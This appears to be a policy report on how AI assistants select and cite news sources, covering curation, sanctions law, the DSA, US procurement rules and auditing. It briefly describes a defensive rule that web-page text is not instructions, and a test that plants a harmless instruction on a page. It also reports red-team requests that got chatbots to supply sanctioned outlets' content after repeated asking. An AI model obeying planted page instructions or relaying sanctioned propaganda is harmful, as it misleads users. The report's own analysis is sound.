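Restricting an assistant to a list of sources almost automatically puts new outlets at a disadvantage, because the list mostly contains publishers its compilers already knew. Local outlets can be at a disadvantage even without a list, if an assistant strongly prefers official sources. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports on a test of five assistants with questions about 100 British towns and cities. ChatGPT went to council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and to local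 news for 0.9%. Those figures seem to cover only questions about council business, since local newspapers received 21.2% on another measure in the test. Searchable, the company behind the test, sells services that help businesses appear in AI answers. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone asking whether a council wasted money, because a council is unlikely to report its own waste on its website.

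Assistants' citations are already concentrated on fewer outlets than readers' web traffic is. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the two using a standard index of market concentration, the sum of each outlet's squared percentage share. The index runs from near 0, for many small outlets, to 10,000 for a single one. In the typical country, it was between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as high for citations as for traffic. The increase was larger in countries where news ownership was less concentrated, so the most varied markets may lose the most variety. An approved list would probably add to this concentration unless whoever compiles it deliberately includes small publishers.

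Lists that reward openness put dissidents at a particular disadvantage. Journalists in exile may hide their names and funders to protect relatives at home. Under NewsGuard's criteria, a site that doesn't disclose its owners, editors and writers loses 17.5 points out of 100, whatever the reason. A central list also gives governments someone to pressure. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) cites this concern about social media, where a few platforms control what users see and a government can pressure them to suppress speech it dislikes. A government could likewise pressure whoever maintains an assistant's list of sources to remove publishers, and users might never learn which ones were missing.

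Restricting sources can disadvantage people who use small languages, because good corpora take money and work to maintain. About 370,000 people speak Icelandic, and Evrópuvefurinn was largely inactive for a decade after the previous accession talks stopped. A company that serves the whole world has little commercial reason to pay editors to keep such a collection current. If it relies on a list of well-known international outlets instead, its Icelandic users get answers based mostly on what foreigners have written about their country.

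Restricting sources can also exclude a minority that turns out to be right. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and many leading newspapers reported those claims prominently and largely uncritically. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a chain of mostly regional newspapers, published some of the most sceptical coverage. An assistant limited to governments and the most prestigious newspapers would have found plenty of support for the false claim and might have missed the best reporting against it. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that automatic filters can similarly drop the only page that has a piece of evidence, and suggests checking whether enough evidence remains after filtering.

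### Who loses when they are not

Without restrictions, the people most at risk are voters who ask about topics with little reliable coverage, known as data voids, and candidates whose opponents publish more. Copied pages can also harm honest publishers by pushing their work out of the few results an assistant reads.

Open search can be especially bad for people whose governments control the press. Carragher found that when people wrote in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations of that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they wrote in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. A Russian speaker might therefore benefit from a list of approved sources that excludes state media, but only if it includes the exiled Russian press.

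Open search does not treat all sources equally either. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that summaries from ChatGPT's search and Google's AI Overviews drew disproportionately on encyclopedias. AI Overviews often listed social platforms among their sources but used little of what people had written there. Both systems also gave more weight to pages that used words of certainty, such as "always" and "definitely". An honest expert who writes "probably" may therefore get less weight than a propagandist who sounds certain, even though no one has blocked the expert's page.

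### Who should choose

The best argument for having developers curate sources is that they already do. Every assistant ranks pages, reads a few and leaves out the rest, which is why *Polistemics* (2026) calls such systems "epistemic gatekeepers". A developer that calls its search open still makes those choices, but less carefully. Developers can also detect things that readers can't, such as dozens of sites registered within minutes. Readers seldom open links, and in the Icelandic study the quality of the writing was not a reliable warning sign.

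The main objection to curation is the power it gives to a few companies. Carragher suggests that how concentrated a reader's sources are may depend more on which assistant they use than on which country they live in. Media regulators mostly control who owns news outlets, and few have any say over what an assistant cites. An error in a popular assistant's list could affect a publisher's reach in dozens of countries at once, whereas a newspaper's misjudgement affects its own readers.

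A second group wants developers to keep search open and disclose which sources they use. Einarsson and colleagues come closest to this view. They argue that people disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and that strict lists concentrate editorial power, which is especially awkward for a public body. They want services to measure and disclose the quality of their sources and leave the choice of remedy to public debate. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. Publishers had no explanation and could only guess at the reason, though it may have been a good one.

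Disclosure does little for a voter who reads one answer and closes the page. It mostly helps journalists, researchers and rival campaigns, who have the time and motivation to examine thousands of answers. They can get a bad source removed, but often only after people have relied on it.

The third position is that users should choose the sources. This avoids giving one company or government control over everyone's sources, and lets people with different values use the publications they trust. Einarsson and colleagues noted in July 2026 that few mainstream systems offered such a choice, but some now do in part. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users of deep research, a slower research tool, can limit it to sites they name or have it prioritise those sites while still searching the rest of the web. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* announced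 that AI Overviews and AI Mode would label links from a user's "Preferred Sources". People had selected more than 345,000 different sites by then. Google describes this as a label on links, so selecting a site doesn't necessarily change what the model reads.

Google also reports that people are twice as likely to click through to a preferred source. People pick sites they already like, so this doesn't show that the label improves their judgement. Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, including a look-alike site that asks its readers to add it. Most people lack the time to compile a list for every subject, but they could choose a curator, such as a library, a broadcaster or a political party, to select sources for them. That would spread the power to choose sources more widely, though someone would have to pay the curators, and a voter who chose a party's list would mostly read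 that party's case.

### The same choice for three kinds of question

Developers should choose the sources for questions of settled procedure, such as where to vote. The location of a polling station doesn't depend on which source a user prefers, and disclosing that the address came from a hobbyist's website is a poor substitute for using the official website. If the assistant has no answer, little is lost, because it can link to the responsible office.

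Choosing sources is harder when the facts are disputed. Fishing was central to the Icelandic campaign, and a voter might have asked how much control over its waters Iceland would keep as an EU member. The trusted list began with 19 EU web addresses. They are the right sources for the text of the EU's fishing rules, but the EU would have been a party to the negotiations, and it had an interest in how Icelanders saw its likely terms. If users chose the sources instead, supporters and opponents of membership could each get an answer that confirmed what they already believed.

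Open search with disclosure is the best starting point for such questions, because new evidence may come from a publisher that no list includes. But it still needs some curation, including a minimum standard of evidence. The developer should publish that standard in general terms and give excluded publishers a way to appeal. When a rumour is hours old, a bad source can do far more harm than a delay, so the assistant should leave the question open.

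Users have the strongest claim to choose their sources on questions of value. Whether closer ties with Europe are worth some loss of sovereignty depends on what a person cares about, and a developer has no special authority to answer. Users should be able to ask for the case as a conservative magazine or a trade union makes it. For users who don't ask for a particular perspective, the assistant needs a default that covers the main positions, regardless of how many pages each side has published. Developers still have to curate that default, but they should select for a range of views rather than agreement with their own.

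A list of sources chosen for factual reliability would do a bad job of explaining the positions people hold. The curated corpus did worst on questions about those positions, which 59% of evaluations found unanswered. Útvarp Saga is an obvious place to learn what some opponents of membership think, even if it may be a poor source on what membership would cost. Excluding outlets like it would have made it harder for voters to understand the side that won.

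Many questions mix all three kinds, so a single rule for a whole site, or even a whole answer, is too crude. For example, one of the Icelandic reviewers flagged a source in an answer about facts, but called it "very appropriate here" when it appeared again in an answer about what people were arguing.

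## What laws require and developers promise

Developers are not entirely free to choose their assistants' sources. The European Union (EU) bans the content of certain Russian outlets, and the US government has set neutrality rules for the language models it buys. Developers have also published their own rules. Few of these rules deal directly with which pages an assistant may read.

| Rule | What it means for sources | Status in December 2026 |
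|---|---|---|
| EU ban on Russian state outlets | Companies may not distribute the listed outlets' content or help others to do so | In force since March 2022 |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections | Binds Google Search now and ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and publish a summary of training data | Main transparency duties in effect |
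| US order on "woke AI" and its memorandum | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies must meet tests of truth-seeking and neutrality | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies |

### Does citing a banned outlet break EU sanctions?

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU prohibited "operators" from broadcasting anything by listed outlets such as RT and Sputnik, or from helping others to broadcast it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), issued on July 2, interprets "operator" to include anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available, whether or not they earn money from it. The case concerned three people in Germany who allegedly posted RT videos on a donation-funded website on four occasions. The court added that the extent and duration of the broadcasting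 don't matter, so a developer could hardly argue that its assistant cites RT too rarely for the ban to apply.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) applies the ban to search engines and to short extracts as well as whole programmes. The European Commission (2022) had already emailed technology companies to say that search engines must remove links to RT and Sputnik, and even short descriptions of their pages, from EU users' results. The Commission described the email as an informal position that did not bind the Commission.

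None of these texts mentions AI assistants, so how the ban applies to them is a matter of interpretation. Links and quotations are the easiest case. If a search engine may not show an RT link, an assistant with web search presumably may not either. The Commission's reasoning about search engines seems to apply just as well to AI platforms, though Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, argues that they don't breach the sanctions directly.

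The ban is harder to apply to summaries. The 2022 email distinguishes between reproducing RT's content and writing something of one's own, but acknowledges that the line can be difficult to draw. An assistant that retells an RT story in new words, as fact, gives the reader the content the ban was meant to keep out. An assistant that mentions RT's claim to rebut it does what the Commission allows journalists to do, which is to use extracts objectively to show what the outlets publish. But that exception appears in the same document that the court called non-binding when it rejected the Commission's narrower definition of "operator", so a developer relying on it would probably also need to argue from the right to freedom of expression.

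The ban also applies to RT content on other websites. The German defendants did not work for RT, and an assistant that cites a Pravda network page with a copied RT story might be in a similar position.

Reporters Without Borders tested compliance in June and August 2026 by asking chatbots for material from sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's assistant refused at first but complied after repeated requests. Meta AI refused. Because the testers asked for the banned material outright, the results don't show how often it turns up in ordinary answers. Meta AI's refusal shows that blocking such requests is technically possible, but most of the companies had not built a reliable way to do it.

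### A sanctioned group that the broadcasting ban does not name

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, the fake human rights group in Demos's July 2026 audit, is under a different kind of sanction. The EU froze its assets in July 2025 and prohibited anyone from providing it with funds or economic resources, according to *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), a release from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). That measure has no provision on broadcasting, so an assistant can cite a "sanctioned outlet" without breaching the broadcasting ban on RT.

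Citing the foundation might still breach the freeze. The Commission has considered a separate freeze with similar terms, and argues that making content from the people under it available, even for free, can amount to providing them with an economic resource, because it gives them visibility they can profit from. If regulators took the same view of the foundation, a favourable citation could be a violation. The argument would be much weaker if the answer identified the foundation as a propaganda operation.

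The audit found that many answers lacked such warnings. Nilsson-Julien reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. Miller (2026), who led the research on 3,000 answers, writes in *AI Manipulation* that the models cited the operation's content through 437 links. These were spread across many sites, which made one source look like several. A developer that blocked only the foundation's own website would have missed many of them.

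### The Digital Services Act and elections

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as one of these search engines on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It had been unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links could count as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that it could, because the law should look at what the service does for its users.

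OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will then have to assess how ChatGPT's search could harm elections, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also lists harm to media pluralism as a risk. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) therefore argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

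The law does not prescribe which sources to use. OpenAI could block look-alike news sites, label them, or argue that they pose little risk, and the Commission would judge whether that was enough. This flexibility is sensible because campaigns change quickly, but nobody will know what the duty requires until the Commission has accepted or rejected some assessments.

Coverage is uneven too. ChatGPT search has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many conversations involve no search. Answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone may fall outside the duties unless the Commission treats the chat function as a system related to search. A voter who asks about a candidate usually can't choose which kind of answer to get. Google Search has been on the list since 2023, and its listing covers AI Overviews. The August decision did not cover Claude, Perplexity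 or the Gemini app. A smaller assistant can cite the same propaganda site as ChatGPT without being required to assess the risk.

### What the AI Act makes developers disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties would help readers recognise an AI-written news site if its operator obeyed the law. They don't require an assistant to disclose who owns its sources or why it chose them.

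The Act requires more disclosure about training data. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of what they trained on, using a Commission template that includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to publish the summary. An outsider could use the list to see whether a large state news agency was a major source. A small network of websites would probably not appear on it, and the list can't show which articles remained after filtering or whether they influenced an answer.

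### The US tests of truth and neutrality

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into their answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily find out about them.

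On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to apply the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They can also request other information, such as results of tests for political bias. An agency can end a contract over a violation, and under the order the vendor may then have to pay for shutting the system down.

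Neither text contains a list of approved sources or a numerical pass mark, so compliance depends largely on how an official reads them. Suppose an agency's assistant ignores the Tri-County Ledger because the site hides its owner. If the vendor discloses this rule and applies it to sites on every side, the assistant should pass both tests. But an official who judged neutrality by counting the excluded sites on each side might still call the rule biased. The order's examples of bias all concern race and gender, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the kind of dogma it covers. A later administration could keep the wording but apply it to different dogmas.

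The order covers what agencies buy. It doesn't regulate the versions of ChatGPT or Claude that voters use, although a company might find it cheaper to give everyone the same model.

### How far the US government can go

The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to tell a private company which sources to include. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court wrote that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. It added that the government can't interfere merely to achieve what the government considers a better balance of views.

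A closer precedent, from a lower court, is *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), in which democracy activists sued the Chinese search company for leaving their writings about China out of its results in the United States. A federal judge in New York ruled that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice, comparing it to a newspaper editor's. On that reasoning, an assistant could lawfully prefer Reuters to RT, but it could also hide every page that criticises Beijing. The ruling gives readers no right to a fair selection.

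Courts may not extend this protection to AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody* whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool. In a 2025 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. A developer that writes down its source rules and has people review them would have a better claim to protection than one that lets the model pick pages by criteria nobody can state.

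The government has more freedom as a customer. It can decide what its own assistants should be like, just as it can specify the contents of a leaflet it commissions. It has much less freedom to use a contract to control what the vendor publishes elsewhere. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a funding condition that required health groups to adopt the government's opinion as their own. A demand that a company change its public assistant or lose its federal contracts would probably face the same objection. The court also ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

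### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them to take an objective point of view by default. On contested topics, they should describe the significant views fairly and give more weight to those with better evidence. The Model Spec also tells models to treat text from web pages as information, not as instructions to follow. This is a defence against hidden instructions, but it does little about false claims on those pages.

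Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. It asks for "appropriate skepticism" towards low-quality or unreliable websites, but doesn't name any such sites or define what makes one unreliable.

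In its guidelines for Gemini, Google promises several points of view on political questions that lack an expert consensus. For AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google tells website owners that a page can appear as a supporting link if it is in the search index and eligible for a text preview. These conditions are only technical, so Google relies heavily on ranking and its spam policies to keep manipulative pages out.

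All three companies prohibit people from using their products for covert influence operations and publish reports on operations they have disrupted. These policies mostly concern what people make with an assistant. An operator who writes fake news by hand, or with another company's model, breaks no OpenAI rule when ChatGPT later reads it. Google comes closer to covering this case, because it blocks domains linked to influence operations from Google News and its Discover feed. Its regular bulletins on these blocks usually give the number of domains and a country but don't name the domains, and a domain blocked from News and Discover may still be used in AI answers.

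The promise of balance can also conflict with the promise of accuracy. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That is good practice in a dispute about taxes, but with an invented story about soldiers' bodies, it can lead to what Miller complained about, models treating the claim as a legitimate part of a debate.

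### Promises that outsiders can check

A promise is testable if an outsider could show that the company has broken it. The outsider needs a clear enough definition of failure and access to the evidence.

| Promise | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: web pages have no authority to give the model orders | Yes, by publishing a page with a harmless instruction and asking about it |
| OpenAI: describe significant views fairly | Partly, by comparing answers to mirrored questions, though people disagree about which views are significant |
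| Anthropic: be sceptical of unreliable websites | Partly, because the company has not defined "unreliable" |
| Google: pages outside the index cannot appear as supporting links | Partly, since a page's owner can check its status but other people can only guess |
| Google: act against attempts to manipulate AI answers | Only case by case, because nobody outside knows what Google missed |
| All three: disrupt influence operations | No, for the same reason |

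In November 2025, Anthropic made its promise of balance easier to test by publishing its evaluation for political even-handedness. The test gives a model mirrored requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for a Republican policy. It checks whether the model put the same effort into both, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. Anyone can rerun the test or object to its questions. But it doesn't grade sources, so an assistant could score 100% even if it cited only newspapers that favour one side.

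OpenAI's main figure is much harder to check. In October 2025 the company estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias, based on applying its own grading method to real conversations that outsiders can't see. That percentage is of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the share among political answers must be higher. OpenAI also left out web search, the part that matters most to anyone worried about planted pages, on the grounds that separate systems find and select the sources.

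### When one authority's duty is another's bias

A developer that follows EU rules can face objections from the US government. In August 2025 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and others that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws such as the DSA could violate US consumer protection law. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans it accused of pressing American platforms to suppress speech. One was Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites. Rating sources had already brought an American company, NewsGuard, into a dispute with the FTC.

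Developers can resolve part of the conflict by applying different rules in different places. In its 2022 email, the Commission asked search engines to remove RT only from results delivered to users in the EU, so an assistant can block RT there and still cite it to users in the United States. This works for web search but not for training, because users everywhere normally get the same model. A developer that removed RT's articles from its training data to avoid legal risk in Europe would also change its model's answers in the United States, where the law behind most sanctions largely exempts news and other informational material.

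The EU's DSA also requires companies to reduce risks that can conflict, including harm to elections and harm to media pluralism. If OpenAI stopped citing small, unrated news sites, it would reduce the first risk and increase the second. The European Media Freedom Act gives media providers more protection on large platforms. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026), these platforms must warn a media provider before removing its content, explain why, and give it 24 hours to reply. ChatGPT counts as a search engine and not a platform, so this rule doesn't protect a publisher it stops citing, such as the honest version of the Ledger.

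Where both governments have authority, the most defensible policy is to apply one published standard of evidence to every outlet and label legal bans as exceptions. For example, an assistant answering a user in Berlin could say that EU law prevents it from showing RT's pages. This would comply with the EU ban and make the US order's disclosure test easier to meet, because the user could see the restriction. The label would not satisfy an official who objects to the restriction itself.

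### What auditors can see, and what they lack

Most outside audits rely on asking questions and reading the answers, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to extract ChatGPT's output automatically. Large audits therefore often use the version that OpenAI sells to developers, as Demos did, and then face the objection that they didn't test the public ChatGPT. The *Washington Post* and NPR tested the consumer products, which gives their results more weight, but few organisations can afford to do that for thousands of questions in several languages.

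From January 2027, the DSA will give researchers who study risks in the EU two kinds of access to ChatGPT. Researchers who meet basic conditions, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is publicly accessible on its interface. It isn't clear how this applies to a chatbot, since a conversation is private even though anyone could ask the same question. Researchers who pass stricter vetting by a national regulator can request internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism.

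The internal records would answer questions that finished answers leave open.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Did the search engine favour a planted page, or did the model? | The queries the assistant sent and the full ranked results, including pages it did not cite |
| Did the page change the answer? | A way to rerun the question without that page |
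| How many people saw the answer? | Daily counts of questions and citations by topic, country and language |
| Why did a publisher disappear from answers? | A dated record of changes to blocklists and ranking rules |
| Did the claim come from training? | A tool for searching the training text |

A request under the DSA could in principle obtain the search results, counts and records of changes, though a company can ask a regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Rerunning a question, however, requires access to a working system, not just data. Developers could voluntarily offer that access through a test version of the assistant that lets approved researchers remove pages from its search results. This would not expose any users' conversations.

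Vetting also takes time. A researcher who applied on the day the fake Talarico video appeared would almost certainly still have been waiting when the polls closed. Daily lists of the domains cited most often in answers to political questions would be more useful near an election than a right to detailed records months later. A developer could publish these lists without revealing its ranking rules, and journalists too could then watch for suspicious new sites.

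No US federal law gives researchers similar rights. Under the budget office's memorandum, vendors give the required documents to the agencies that buy their models, but the agencies don't have to publish them. Someone studying Dana Keller's race could ask ChatGPT about her a thousand times and record every link, but would have no right to see the pages it read but didn't link to.
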